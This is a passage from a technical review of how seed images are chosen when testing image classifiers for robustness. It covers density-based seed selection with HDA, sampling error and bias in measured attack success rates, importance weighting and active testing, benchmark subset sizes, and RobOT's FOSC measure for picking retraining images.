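HDA then uses a genetic algorithm to look for failures near each seed. The limit on perturbation size comes from the data. If the two closest images with different labels are 2r apart, a change smaller than r should not turn one class into another. The limits were about 25 grey levels per pixel for MNIST and 8 for SVHN and CIFAR-10.

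The search has two aims that conflict. A larger change is more likely to cause a failure, while a smaller one looks more like the seed. HDA handles them in two stages:

1. Make 1,000 copies of the seed, each with random noise within the budget.
2. Score each copy by J, the score of the strongest wrong class minus the score of the correct class. A positive J is a failure.
3. Pick parents, favouring copies with high scores. Pairs of parents swap half their pixels, and the algorithm changes a few pixels at random.
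4. Once most copies are failures, switch to the score J + αL, where L rewards similarity to the seed and α sets its weight. If most copies stop failing, switch back to J.
5. Stop after 500 rounds, or earlier if the best score levels off.

A standard genetic algorithm that used J + αL from the start found no failures once α was large. With two stages, about 60% of the copies were still failures.

### Results for seed selection

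Huang and colleagues tested ten networks on each of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CelebA (photographs of celebrities' faces). They compared sets of 100 HDA seeds with random seeds, seeds with high Gini impurity and seeds with high distance-based surprise. The table leaves out surprise, whose results were close to those for Gini impurity. The last three columns give the logarithm of the share of small changes that cause a failure, so a value closer to zero means a more fragile seed.

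| Dataset | Density: random | Gini | HDA | Log failure share: random | Gini | HDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.0034 | 0.0018 | 0.0293 | −64.7 | −65.2 | −22.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.0033 | 0.0017 | 0.0226 | −15.0 | −15.3 | −1.2 |
| SVHN | 0.0032 | 0.0008 | 0.0132 | −53.3 | −53.6 | −8.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0033 | 0.0018 | 0.0397 | −13.8 | −14.8 | −2.5 |
| CelebA | 0.0034 | 0.0005 | 0.0118 | −17.7 | −17.3 | −1.6 |

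If the reported values are natural logarithms, about 8% of small changes to a typical HDA seed on CIFAR-10 cause a failure, compared with one in a million for a random seed. HDA seeds also had 3 to 12 times the density of random ones, partly because the method selects for density.

The Gini impurity results support the original objection, because the uncertain images had only 15% to 55% of the density of random ones. But the uncertain images also appear no more fragile than random ones, which is hard to reconcile with the experiments by Zhi and colleagues and by Suya and colleagues, where uncertain seeds failed much more often. Huang and colleagues suggest that these scores favour misclassified images, which are usually unlike the training data. That would explain the low density but not the apparent robustness. The table is therefore weak evidence that HDA finds more fragile seeds than a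 simple confidence score does.

The comparison also includes no set of seeds chosen by density alone or separation alone, so it shows that combining the two beats random selection, but not how much each contributes.

The benefit of HDA seeds depended on how the tool made its mutants. The next table gives the failure rate with random seeds, then with HDA seeds.

| Dataset | Coverage-guided noise | PGD | HDA's own search |
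|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.02%; 3% | 42%; 79% | 21%; 68% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 15%; 49% | 100%; 100% | 100%; 100% |
| SVHN | 1%; 14% | 95%; 99% | 84%; 99% |
| CIFAR-10 | 15%; 45% | 100%; 100% | 100%; 100% |
| CelebA | 8%; 29% | 99%; 100% | 100%; 100% |

Huang and colleagues describe these rates as shares of seeds in one place and shares of test images in another, so the columns may not be comparable, but the pattern within each column is clear. Better seeds helped random noise on every dataset, but they could hardly help PGD where it already succeeded from nearly every random seed. This fits the earlier estimate that seed choice matters most for undirected mutations.

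HDA had more room to improve on other attacks when the networks were adversarially trained. On adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, HDA caused failures at a rate of 87%, compared with 46% for PGD and 42% for AutoAttack, a strong combination of attacks. On MNIST the rates were 37%, 1% and 5%. PGD and AutoAttack evidently started from ordinary seeds, since their test images had no higher density than random ones. Much of HDA's lead may therefore come from its seeds rather than its search.

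HDA is slower than PGD, a gradient attack. With the same kind of seeds, HDA took 204 seconds on MNIST and 709 seconds on CIFAR-10, while PGD took 0.03 and 10 seconds. But HDA needed no gradients, and its mutants looked more like the originals.

### The effect after retraining

Huang and colleagues also retrained networks on the failures. They drew 10,000 images from the estimated distribution, generated up to 50,000 failing mutants from them, and added the mutants to the training data. They then measured global robustness as weighted accuracy on a separate set of failures near the same 10,000 images. The original networks scored 0% because the set contained only images they had misclassified.

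| Mutants added | MNIST: HDA | MNIST: PGD | SVHN: HDA | SVHN: PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 90% | 46% | 51% | 46% |
| 5,000 | 97% | 84% | 87% | 73% |
| 50,000 | 99% | 91% | 91% | 70% |

With 50,000 mutants, both methods used all 10,000 seeds, so seed selection could not have caused the difference in the last row. On MNIST, HDA's lead was largest with few mutants, as one would expect if seed selection helped. On SVHN, the lead grew from 5 to 21 percentage points as selection mattered less, so most of it probably came from the way HDA alters images.

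The measure also favours HDA, because the failures in the evaluation set looked similar to their seeds, as HDA's mutants do, whereas PGD makes more visible changes. The gain in robustness also came with lower accuracy on ordinary SVHN test images. Retraining with 50,000 mutants reduced accuracy from 95% to 81% for HDA and to 64% for PGD. With 500 mutants, it stayed above 93% for both.

### When the training data do not match use

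HDA estimates density from the training images, so it assumes that future images will resemble them, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. Developers often collect similar numbers of images for every class, even classes that are rare in use, so that the classifier learns all of them. A density estimate from such data would make a rare traffic sign look as common as a stop sign.

The choice of profile can change the result a great deal. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) gives an example in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another. A user who asked four questions of the first kind for every one of the second would get right answers about 84% of the time, while a user with the opposite mix would get them about 62% of the time.

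Zhao and colleagues reply that estimating density takes no labels. A tester can use raw images from an earlier version of the system, from simulations or from the system in operation, and update the estimate as new images arrive. However, a log may contain few images. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), which concerns teams of language models, therefore sorts inputs into a few groups and estimates a range for the frequency of each. If m of M logged inputs belong to a group, the range is from m / (M + s) to (m + s) / (M + s), where s is a small constant. For example, if 5 of 100 logged images show fog and s is 2, the estimated share of foggy images is between 4.9% and 6.9%. With 500 of 10,000, the range shrinks to about 5.00% to 5.02%.

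If the profile changes later, the tester can use the old test results to update the failure rates without running another test. Wohlin proposed this for ordinary software in *Re-Certification of Software Reliability without Re-Testing*. Suppose region B above becomes ten times as common. Failures in B would then make up 1.2% of all inputs, more than failures in A. The best seeds for the next test would also change.

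### Can a model tell how common an image is?

Density estimates for images can be badly wrong. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained generative models on CIFAR-10 and found that they gave higher density to SVHN house numbers than to CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles. When a house number was paired with a CIFAR-10 image, the Glow model gave the house number higher density about 94% of the time.

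The same bias affects rankings within a dataset, which is the case that matters for seeds. In *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, Lu, Hao and Chen (2026) sorted the CIFAR-10 test images by estimated density using several kinds of network. Images with smooth backgrounds and few details had the highest estimates, and busy, textured images the lowest. For four of the networks, the rank correlation between estimated density and JPEG compressibility was between 0.58 and 0.90. Even networks trained on a single complicated image produced much the same order. A tester who relied on these estimates would mostly choose plain images, whether or not they were common in use.

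Even a perfect density estimate can mislead, because the point of highest density need not be near any typical image. For example, if a list of 3,072 numbers, as many as a CIFAR-10 image has, is drawn at random from a standard bell curve, the density is highest where every number is zero. Yet nearly all such lists lie about 55 units from that point, because there is so much more space further out. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) proposes this mismatch as the reason generative models can give higher densities to other datasets than to their own training data. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (2024) reports that image generators gave their highest densities to blurry pictures and cartoons, although the training data contained no cartoons.

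HDA partly avoids the problem by estimating density from short codes instead of pixels. In *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) found that such reversals were rare in data with few dimensions and in features from trained networks. When they used the density of image features to detect unusual inputs, AUROC was 0.95 for CIFAR-10 but only 0.58 for SVHN, though the other methods did no better on SVHN. Detecting unusual images is also easier than ranking ordinary ones by how common they are.

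The codes have to capture what the images show, but HDA's codes did so only for the simpler datasets. Huang and colleagues grouped images by code and scored how well the groups matched the true classes, from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect match). The score was 0.57 for MNIST and 0.59 for Fashion-MNIST, but 0.11 for CIFAR-10 and 0.02 for SVHN. The density figures for CIFAR-10 and SVHN may therefore reflect colour or brightness more than content.

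Better features may not be enough. *Asleep at the Wheel* (2026) tested whether density, computed on features from a modern video model, could pick out the relevant clips from 83 driving videos. Average precision was 0.30, compared with 0.24 by chance. A simple classifier trained on the same features from labelled clips reached 0.50.

Before using density scores to choose seeds, a tester can sort the pool by score and look at the images at both ends. If the order closely follows JPEG file size, the score probably measures how simple an image is. Counting images in groups that people can recognise, such as night, rain or each type of road sign, is cruder but easier to check. The tester can then choose the most fragile images within each group and give more seeds to the common groups.

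### Rare images that matter more

Images of a pedestrian lying in the road are rare, so choosing seeds only by frequency would leave them almost untested. But missing such a pedestrian is much worse than misreading a hundred parking signs. The National Academies' *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1999) says more generally that a description of how software will be used must include exceptional cases as well as common ones.

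The usual reply is to count the cost of a failure as well as its frequency. Williams (2014), in *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, teaches a method based on Musa's work that uses both to divide test cases among a program's functions. For a classifier, the priority of a region would be

frequency × failure rate × cost of a failure

Region B outranks region A if a failure in B does a little over four times as much harm as a failure in A. HDA has no term for harm, but a tester could multiply its ranking score by an estimate of the harm per failure. That estimate should come from a safety analysis of the whole system, because the harm from a wrong label depends on what the car or the doctor does next.

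Rare inputs also matter more as a system improves. *A Statistical Analysis of Operational Profile Driven Testing* concludes from a statistical model that choosing tests by how often inputs occur in use helps to raise reliability, but not when the required reliability is very high. By then developers have presumably fixed most of the common faults, and the remaining faults are spread over many rare situations.

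Zhao and colleagues suggest a cautious way to account for untested cells. The tester tests the most common cells until they cover, say, 99% of expected use, then assumes that every input in the remaining 1% fails. If the failure rate in the tested cells is 2%, the overall failure rate is at most 0.99 × 2% + 1%, or about 3%. The tester cannot use this bound to claim fewer than one failure in a hundred inputs unless the tests cover more than 99% of use. The bound also assumes that the usage profile and the measured failure rates are accurate.

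Some testers look for rare images. CIT4DNN, for example, generates them from unusual combinations of values in a latent code. *Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation* (2025) criticises this approach because the classifier may not get a rare image wrong. A tester could address this by reserving part of the budget for the most fragile of the rare images.

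The operational profile is little help against an attacker, who will pick whichever image fools the classifier, however unusual it is. Zhao and colleagues left deliberate attacks out of their definition because a probability distribution cannot easily describe what attackers will choose. Fragility is therefore the better guide for a security test, provided the attacker could submit the image.

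## How much does the choice of seeds change a measured robustness figure?

A tester who picks the most fragile images will find failures quickly, but the share of those seeds that fail is not the classifier's failure rate. In one large experiment on ImageNet, the same attack succeeded on 53% of the images with the most confident predictions and 86% of those with the least confident predictions. Failure rates measured on random draws vary much less. With 1,000 seeds, most draws should give a rate within about three percentage points of the pool's true rate.

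### Finding failures and estimating how often they occur

If the aim is to find failures, any valid failure counts, however the tester found it. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) argues that an average figure, such as 90% accuracy under attack, gives no information about the images that are easiest to attack. The kind of audit it proposes looks for those images and treats a failure as more severe if a smaller change causes it. Some defences come with a mathematical guarantee that no change below a certain size can alter the label. A single valid counterexample disproves such a guarantee, even if the seed was atypical.

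An estimate of how often the classifier fails is different, because the seeds then stand in for all the images the tester did not try. The usual figure is robust accuracy, the share of images that the classifier labels correctly and keeps labelling correctly under every change within the perturbation budget. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) points out that testers can measure this only for a particular finite set of images. Even for those images, an attack gives only an upper bound, because it can miss failures. A stronger attack lowers the figure, but so does a more fragile set of seeds, and a reader who sees only the final percentage cannot tell which was responsible.

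### An experiment with 19,025 seeds

*Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* (Ozbulak et al., 2021) tested how much the seeds matter when everything else stays the same. The study started with the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and kept the 19,025 that seven models all classified correctly. Five of the models were convolutional networks, the oldest being AlexNet from 2012, and two were vision transformers, a newer design, in base (ViT-B) and large (ViT-L) sizes.

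They used three attacks. PGD is the step-by-step attack described earlier, MI-FGSM adds momentum from previous steps to it, and CW searches for a change of small Euclidean length. The limit was 38 grey levels per pixel, which is generous compared with the 4 or 8 common in benchmarks. For each seed and each model, the procedure was:

1. Pick a wrong class at random and attack the model until it gives that class. If the attack runs out of steps, pick another class, up to five times.
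2. After every step, show the altered image to the other six models.
3. Count a success for each of those models that misclassifies it, and keep the smallest change that worked.

An attack therefore succeeds if the altered image transfers to a model that the attack did not use. Ozbulak and colleagues chose this measure because attacks on a model with known parameters nearly always work, so their success rates would differ little.

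They then drew 1,000 seeds at random, the number that seemed most common in earlier papers, and calculated the success rate for each pair of models. They repeated the draw 10,000 times. The table gives the PGD results for the two transformers.

| | ViT-L attacked, ViT-B tested | ViT-B attacked, ViT-L tested |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest of 10,000 random draws | 61.7% | 38.7% |
| Average draw | 67.2% | 44.7% |
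| Highest of 10,000 random draws | 74.0% | 51.2% |
| Most confident tenth of the images | 52.6% | 27.5% |
| Least confident tenth of the images | 86.0% | 72.8% |

The paper's main result is a difference of up to 12.5 points between random draws, the span in the right-hand column. Ozbulak and colleagues conclude that researchers can get conflicting results even when they choose seeds at random.

### How much of the spread is ordinary chance?

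Nearly all of the 12.5 points is what chance alone would produce. If a share p of the pool fails and the tester draws n seeds at random, the standard error, which is the typical distance between the sample's rate and the pool's, is

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.672 and n = 1,000, the standard error is 1.5 points. The highest and lowest of 10,000 draws normally lie a little under four standard errors above and below the average, so the expected span is about 11 points for the left-hand column and 12 for the right. The observed spans were 12.3 and 12.5. A slight excess is unsurprising in the headline figure because it is the largest across many pairs of models.

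The same span would appear with any set of images that had these success rates, even if no image were unusually fragile. The span also runs from the unluckiest to the luckiest of 10,000 researchers, whereas a single researcher has a 95% chance of getting a figure within three points of the average. Two researchers who draw separate sets will usually get figures less than about four points apart, but a gap of that size is still enough to reverse the ranking of two attacks that are two points apart.

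Ozbulak and colleagues also report a span of only 7.6 points for a pool from which they had removed unsuitable images. Random sampling from that pool should still give a span of about 11 points, so the removal cannot fully explain the smaller figure, which needs careful interpretation.

The last two rows of the table are much stronger evidence that the images matter. Choosing by confidence moved the success rate by 33 points in one direction and 45 in the other. Even if each of those averages came from only 1,000 images, a difference of 33 points would be about 17 standard errors. Using more seeds would reduce the sampling error but not the bias from choosing them by confidence.

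### Other signs of fragile images

Ozbulak and colleagues found the same pattern without using confidence. They altered the seeds with uniform noise, Gaussian noise or a change in contrast, within the same limit of 38 grey levels. These changes don't use gradients, yet at least one of them changed at least one model's answer for 9,615 images, about half the pool. They call these images fragile and the other 9,410 "hard", meaning hard to attack. They also use "hard" to mean hard to classify when they describe the filter, and reading it that way here would reverse the result.

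PGD images made on ViT-L fooled ViT-B for 81% of the fragile seeds and 53% of the others. Between two older networks, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, the figures were 51% and 15%. Half the pool was fragile, mostly because of the weakest models. Gaussian noise changed SqueezeNet's prediction for 36% of the images and each transformer's for 3%.

For individual images, confidence only moderately predicts how easily an attack succeeds. Each seed had 42 chances to transfer, one for each ordered pair of different models. Under PGD, the number of successful transfers had a correlation of 0.61 with one minus the top probability, and 0.58 with the ratio of the second probability to the first. The same two scores had correlations of −0.60 and −0.64 with the Euclidean size of the smallest change that worked, so less certain images tended to need smaller changes, which is consistent with the earlier argument about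 the logit gap. A correlation of 0.6 accounts for a little over a third of the variation. With MI-FGSM, the correlations with transfer were only 0.43 and 0.42.

The filter probably makes the pool more uniform than most, because it kept only images that all seven models, including AlexNet, classified correctly. This removed 62% of the validation set. A tester who filters with one modern network would keep many images that AlexNet gets wrong, and confidence might matter more among those images.

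The measured figure also depends on what counts as a failure. In a follow-up, *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (2021), Ozbulak and colleagues found that 71% of the images that transferred ended up in one of the five classes the model had ranked highest for the seed. Many of these classes are close in meaning. A tester who did not count such confusions would report far fewer failures from the same seeds.

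### Seeds chosen without looking at any classifier

More recent work suggests that a set of seeds can be biased even if nobody uses a classifier to choose them. In *OTI*, Liang, Liu and Pun (2026) ranked all 50,000 ImageNet validation images by object texture intensity, which is the total strength of the edges inside the main object divided by the size of the whole image. The score is low if the object is small or has little texture, as with a sturgeon in murky water.

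In one experiment, researchers attacked one network and tested the altered images on eight others. The lowest-scoring 10% of images had a success rate 13.4 percentage points higher than randomly selected images, averaged over six attacks. The difference was 12.2 points against six adversarially trained models, and 6.8 points when the attacker aimed for a particular wrong class.

Part of this difference may come from images that the classifiers already got wrong. Liang and colleagues divide successes by all the images in the set and do not mention removing misclassified ones, and they argue that small, plain objects are difficult to classify. They also ran each experiment only once, but a difference of 13 points on 5,000 images is far beyond sampling error. Someone who builds a test set from clear photographs with a large, detailed object in the middle will probably make every classifier look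 more robust without meaning to.

### A worked example of the bias

Suppose a pool has 10,000 images. The 1,000 with the lowest confidence fail 60% of the time, and the other 9,000 fail 10% of the time. That makes 600 + 900 = 1,500 failures, so the true failure rate is 15%.

A tester who takes half the seeds from each group will see (60% + 10%) / 2 = 35%. This is more than twice the true rate, although every failure is real. The tester can correct it by giving each group its share of the pool:

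0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 10% = 15%

If all the seeds come from the low-confidence group, the tester measures a 60% failure rate and cannot correct it, because the test contains no information about the other 9,000 images. The true rate could be anywhere from 6%, if none of those images fails, to 96%, if all of them do. The starting sets in Zhi and colleagues' main comparison have this problem because they contain only the seeds with the 200 lowest PCS values. They are fine for finding failures, but the share of them that fail doesn't measure how robust the network is.

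The table shows what a tester could expect from 200 seeds.

| Low-confidence seeds out of 200 | Seeds that fail | Raw rate | After weighting | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 20 (random draw) | 30 | 15% | 15% | 2.5 points |
| 31 | 36 | 18% | 15% | 2.3 points |
| 100 | 70 | 35% | 15% | 2.7 points |
| 200 | 120 | 60% | impossible | unknown |

The second row is the best split for estimating the rate. In general, the estimate is most precise when each group's share of the seeds is proportional to its size times √(p × (1 − p)), where p is its failure rate. The tester must guess these rates beforehand or estimate them from a small pilot test. The half-and-half sample finds twice as many failing seeds as a random draw, but its estimate is slightly less precise because only 100 seeds represent 90% of the pool.

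### Importance weighting

The correction also works when images have different chances of being picked. This is importance weighting, in which a result counts for less if the tester was more likely to pick that image. In a pool of N images, an image with a chance q of being picked on one draw gets a weight of roughly 1 / (N × q).

In the half-and-half sample, each low-confidence image has a 0.5 / 1,000 chance of being picked on each draw, so its weight is 0.2. Each of the other images has a 0.5 / 9,000 chance, so its weight is 1.8. The 60 low-confidence failures count as 12 and the 10 other failures count as 18, so the weighted failure rate is 30 out of 200, which is again 15%.

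Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, applied this to the problem of measuring a model's error when labels are expensive. They note that picking the images on which a model is least certain will probably overstate its error, since such images tend to be harder than average. Because a tester normally picks each image only once, the pool shrinks as the test goes on, and the weight for the m-th of M images becomes

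v = 1 + (N − M) / (N − m) × (1 / ((N − m + 1) × q) − 1)

If the tester gets through the whole pool, N − M is zero, every weight is 1, and the estimate is the plain average.

With this method, every image must have some chance of selection, or its failures can never enter the estimate. That chance must not be tiny either. If an image is a fiftieth as likely to be selected as it would be in a random draw, its weight is about 50, and one failure from it would raise an estimate based on 200 seeds by 25 points. Kossen and colleagues therefore set a minimum probability for every image.

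Weighting removes the bias whatever score the tester uses, but a poor score makes the estimate less precise, as *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) also points out. Random sampling is unbiased too, so the weighted method is worthwhile only if its estimates vary less from one sample to the next.

Choosing test images by the model's own uncertainty can give a worse estimate than choosing them at random. This happened when Kossen and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on only 250 Fashion-MNIST images and chose test images by entropy, presumably because the network was confidently wrong about some images, which were therefore rarely chosen. Scores from an ensemble, a group of separately trained networks, worked better because the networks made different mistakes. With an ensemble and a normal amount of training data, the tester needed about a quarter as many labels as with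 random selection on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and about half as many on CIFAR-100.

These experiments measured errors on unaltered images. A robustness tester would measure successful attacks instead of these errors, and would save attack time instead of labelling work. The arithmetic is the same, but the size of the saving could be different.

*Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) supplements the test results with easily computed predictions for the untested images. Suppose a confidence score predicts that 12% of the pool will fail. If the weighted failure rate among the tested seeds is 3 percentage points higher than the score predicted for them, the estimate becomes 15%. The best seeds are those on which the prediction is likely to be wrong, rather than those likely to fail. The method also gives confidence intervals that are valid for large samples.

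### Testing for both aims at once

Software testers have developed similar methods under the name "operational testing", which estimates accuracy on the images that a system receives in use. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (2019) describes a method that chooses a sample using the network's internal representation of the images. The method needed about half as many labels as random sampling to reach the same precision.

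A good classifier makes few errors on a representative sample, so *Iterative Assessment and Improvement of DNN Operational Accuracy* (2023) favors sampling as many likely errors as possible while keeping the accuracy estimate unbiased. *Operation is the hardest teacher* (2021) introduced DeepEST, a tool that selects likely errors more often and then corrects the estimate for the unequal selection probabilities. On four networks and three datasets, its estimates were accurate compared with those of existing sampling methods, and it generally found many more errors. *DeepSample* (2024) formalizes the same two aims of getting an unbiased estimate with the smallest possible variance and exposing as many failures as possible.

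In the worked example, the estimate was most precise with 31 low-confidence seeds, but the test found the most failures with 200. A tester who wants both a precise estimate and many failures can choose a number in between and weight the results, or run two tests and report their figures separately. Weighting can also make the estimate apply to images in use instead of the pool, if the tester knows how common each kind of image is in use.

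### Attacking a few images and predicting the rest

Ngnawé and colleagues use confidence in another way, without choosing any seeds by it. To estimate a network's robust accuracy on 10,000 test images, they proceed as follows:

1. Draw 500 images at random and use an attack to measure how far each one is from the decision boundary.
2. Find the logit gap that best separates the fragile images from the robust ones in this sample, so that the share above it matches the sample's robust accuracy.
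3. Count how many of the 10,000 images the network classifies correctly with a gap above that threshold.

The random draw in the first step keeps the sample representative, and the confidence scores supply the other information needed for the estimate. The estimates were close to the published robust accuracies for networks in which the logit gap tracks distance well. In most cases, the average error was below two points with only 300 images. The estimates were inaccurate for the two networks in which the gap tracks distance poorly.

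The saving is less clear than it seems. If a network's robust accuracy is 50%, a tester who attacks 300 random images and reports the share that survive will be off by 2.3 points on average. An error slightly below two points would be only a small improvement on that.

### How benchmarks fix their images

Researchers usually avoid disputes about seeds by all using the same ones. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public ranking of robust classifiers, all tested with AutoAttack. The ranking uses the full CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 test sets. Attacking all 50,000 ImageNet validation images would take too long, so Croce and colleagues drew a fixed set of 5,000 at random and published the image IDs. The ranking is still in use, and *VanillaBench* (2026) took 30 robust ImageNet models from it.

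AutoAttack makes random choices, so Croce and colleagues ran it with four random starts. Robust accuracy varied by less than 0.02 percentage points. For an ImageNet model with a robust accuracy of 25.3%, the standard error from sampling 5,000 images is about 0.6 points, roughly 60 times the variation between attack runs on that model. A paper that repeats only the attack and reports the spread will therefore greatly understate the uncertainty. Estimating the uncertainty from the choice of seeds requires either repeated draws of seeds or the formula for the standard error.

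Fixed images help most with comparisons, because both models are tested on the same easy and difficult seeds. Suppose that, among the 5,000 images, model A passes and model B fails on 150, while B passes and A fails on 100. A leads by one percentage point, with a standard error of 0.3 points. If each model had been tested on its own 5,000 images, with robust accuracies near 25%, the standard error would be 0.9 points, and the lead could easily be due to chance.

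Many papers use smaller subsets to save time. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) used a fixed set of 512 randomly drawn images, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) used 1,024 validation images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used a fixed quarter of the CIFAR test images. The table shows how far the rate measured on a random subset of each size can be from the true rate, if the true rate is 50%.

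| Images | Example | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* | 2.2 points | ±4.3 points |
| 1,000 | Ozbulak and colleagues | 1.6 points | ±3.1 points |
| 2,500 | *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* | 1.0 point | ±2.0 points |
| 5,000 | RobustBench, ImageNet | 0.7 points | ±1.4 points |

*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* justifies its subset of 512 images by comparing earlier models' results on that subset with those in RobustBench. For most models, the two results were within 1.5 points of each other. With a standard error of about two points, a random subset has roughly an even chance of agreeing that closely for any one model. The models were also all tested on the same 512 images, so if the subset is typical for one model, it will probably be typical for the others. The comparison supports using those particular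 images, but it does not show that 512 images are generally enough.

### What a report should disclose about its seeds

*RoBIC* (2021) repeats researchers' common complaint that no two papers report the same statistics for the same attack, model and set of images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* discloses its methods well. It reports what share of the test images it used and how they were drawn, states that it left out one of AutoAttack's attacks and cut the steps from 100 to 40, and estimates that its accuracies are about 0.5 points too high as a result.

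A reader needs the following to interpret a robustness figure:

- The pool, and which images the tester removed from it. If several models had to classify an image correctly, the report should name them, since one weak model can remove much of the pool.
- The number of seeds and the rule for choosing them. For a confidence score, this includes which model supplied the confidence.
- Each image's chance of selection, if the chances were unequal, and whether the result is weighted.
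- The identification numbers of the seeds, so that others can test the same ones.
- What the percentage is a share of. One CIFAR-10 model in RobustBench has an accuracy of 89.5% without an attack and 62.8% with one. Its failure rate is 37.2% if existing errors count, and 29.8% among the images it first classified correctly.
- The margin of error from the draw of seeds, separately from any variation between attack runs.

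Fuzzing results should also include the number of mutants per seed. Suppose a tool makes 100 mutants from each of 200 seeds, and 30% of the 20,000 mutants fail. If the mutants were independent, the standard error of the failure rate would be 0.3 percentage points. But mutants of the same seed tend to fail or pass together. If the correlation between their results is 0.5, the standard error is 2.3 points, about the same as for 400 independent tests. Doubling the number of mutants per seed would hardly reduce it, whereas doubling the number of randomly drawn seeds would reduce it to 1.6 points.

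## Which seeds give failures that improve the model?

No method of choosing seeds has reliably produced failures that are more useful for retraining. In experiments by Zhi and colleagues, low-confidence seeds produced the most failures. Compared with failures from random seeds, these were less useful on one check and slightly more useful on another.

A neural network has no faulty line of code to fix, so developers add the failing images to the training data, each with its seed's label, and train the network further. *Robust Active Learning* (2021) compares this process to one round of active learning, in which developers choose the images that would improve a model most if it were trained on them. In this sense, a failure is useful if training on it also corrects the network's errors on images it has not seen.

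### Two ways to measure the benefit

A retrained network will get most of its new training images right, so testers measure the benefit on other altered images. They can use held-out failures, which come from the same testing tools but were not used for retraining. They can also use adversarial examples from other attacks, which show whether the network resists kinds of changes it was not trained on.

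A network that does well on one kind of altered image can do badly on another. In *RobOT*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021) retrained networks on images from two gradient attacks, PGD and its one-step version FGSM, then tested them on failures from DeepXplore, DLFuzz and ADAPT (a tool by Lee and colleagues that keeps revising which neurons it targets). Depending on the tool, average accuracy was 72% to 80% on MNIST but 14% to 19% on CIFAR-10.

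Both checks can overstate the benefit. Held-out failures may be mutants of the same seeds as the retraining images, and a network trained on a rotated 8 should fairly easily classify the same 8 with added noise. Adversarial examples can become less effective after retraining, because an attack targets one network's decision boundary and retraining moves that boundary. The retrained network may classify the old attack images correctly and still fail under a new attack. Wang and colleagues define robustness as accuracy under attacks on the network being measured, but they describe a single set of 20,000 attack images per dataset, which suggests they reused the old images.

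Retraining can reduce accuracy on unaltered images, so developers also need to check for this. In the RobOT experiments, that accuracy fell by less than 0.3 percentage points on three datasets and by 1.7 points on SVHN.

### How RobOT measures the strength of a test image

RobOT is a testing tool that alternates between fuzzing and retraining until the network reaches a robustness target or the budget runs out. For retraining, it has to select the test images that are worth training on. Wang and colleagues point out that high losses, which mark images the network gets badly wrong, are easier to reach around some seeds than others. Ranking test images by loss would therefore mostly favour images from the weakest seeds.

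They instead ask how close a test image is to the highest loss available around its own seed. Their measure is the first-order stationary condition (FOSC):

c(x_t) = max (x − x_t) · ∇L(x_t), over all x within the budget ε of x₀

Here x₀ is the seed, x_t the test image and ∇L(x_t) the gradient of the loss at the test image. The formula estimates how much further the loss could rise without exceeding the budget. If the budget limits the change to each pixel, the answer is

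c(x_t) = ε × ‖∇L(x_t)‖₁ − (x_t − x₀) · ∇L(x_t)

where ‖∇L(x_t)‖₁ is the sum of the absolute slopes. The first term is the rise from moving every pixel by the full budget in the best direction. The second is the part of that rise that the test image has already used.

Suppose an image has two pixels, the budget is 8 grey levels, and the slopes are +0.03 and −0.01 everywhere.

| Change to the two pixels | Largest possible rise | Rise already used | FOSC |
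|---|---|---|---|
| +2, −2 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| +8, +8 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| +8, −8 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0 |

The last image has a FOSC of zero because no allowed change would raise its loss further.

For a budget on Euclidean length, Wang and colleagues give a shorter formula, ε × ‖∇L(x_t)‖₂, which is the size of the loss gradient multiplied by a constant. It leaves out the second term because they measure the budget from the test image instead of the seed. A low value means only that the loss is flat, as it also is at the clear 8. With either formula, a tester can identify a strong test image only by also checking that the loss is high.

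### From seeds to retraining images

RobOT's fuzzing algorithm starts from a given set of seeds. Zhi and colleagues built their gradient-based sets by preferring seeds with large loss gradients, a rule they credit to RobOT.

From each seed, RobOT follows the gradient of an objective much like DLFuzz's, with FOSC in place of the neuron outputs:

(probabilities of the next four classes − probability of the current class) + λ × FOSC

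The search collects images from both ends of the FOSC scale. It keeps a mutant for further mutation if its FOSC is the highest so far or almost zero, and records the mutant as a failure if its label has also changed.

A developer with too many failures can also use FOSC to choose among them. One rule takes half from the failures with the lowest values and half from those with the highest, which mixes strong and weak test images. Another divides the range of values into equal sections and takes the same number of failures from each.

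Wang and colleagues compared these rules with choosing the images with the highest Gini impurity, as in DeepGini. They made four large collections of test images, one with the two attacks and one with each of the three coverage-guided tools. They used each rule to pick between 1% and 10% of a collection, retrained the network on the chosen images, and measured its accuracy on the attack images.

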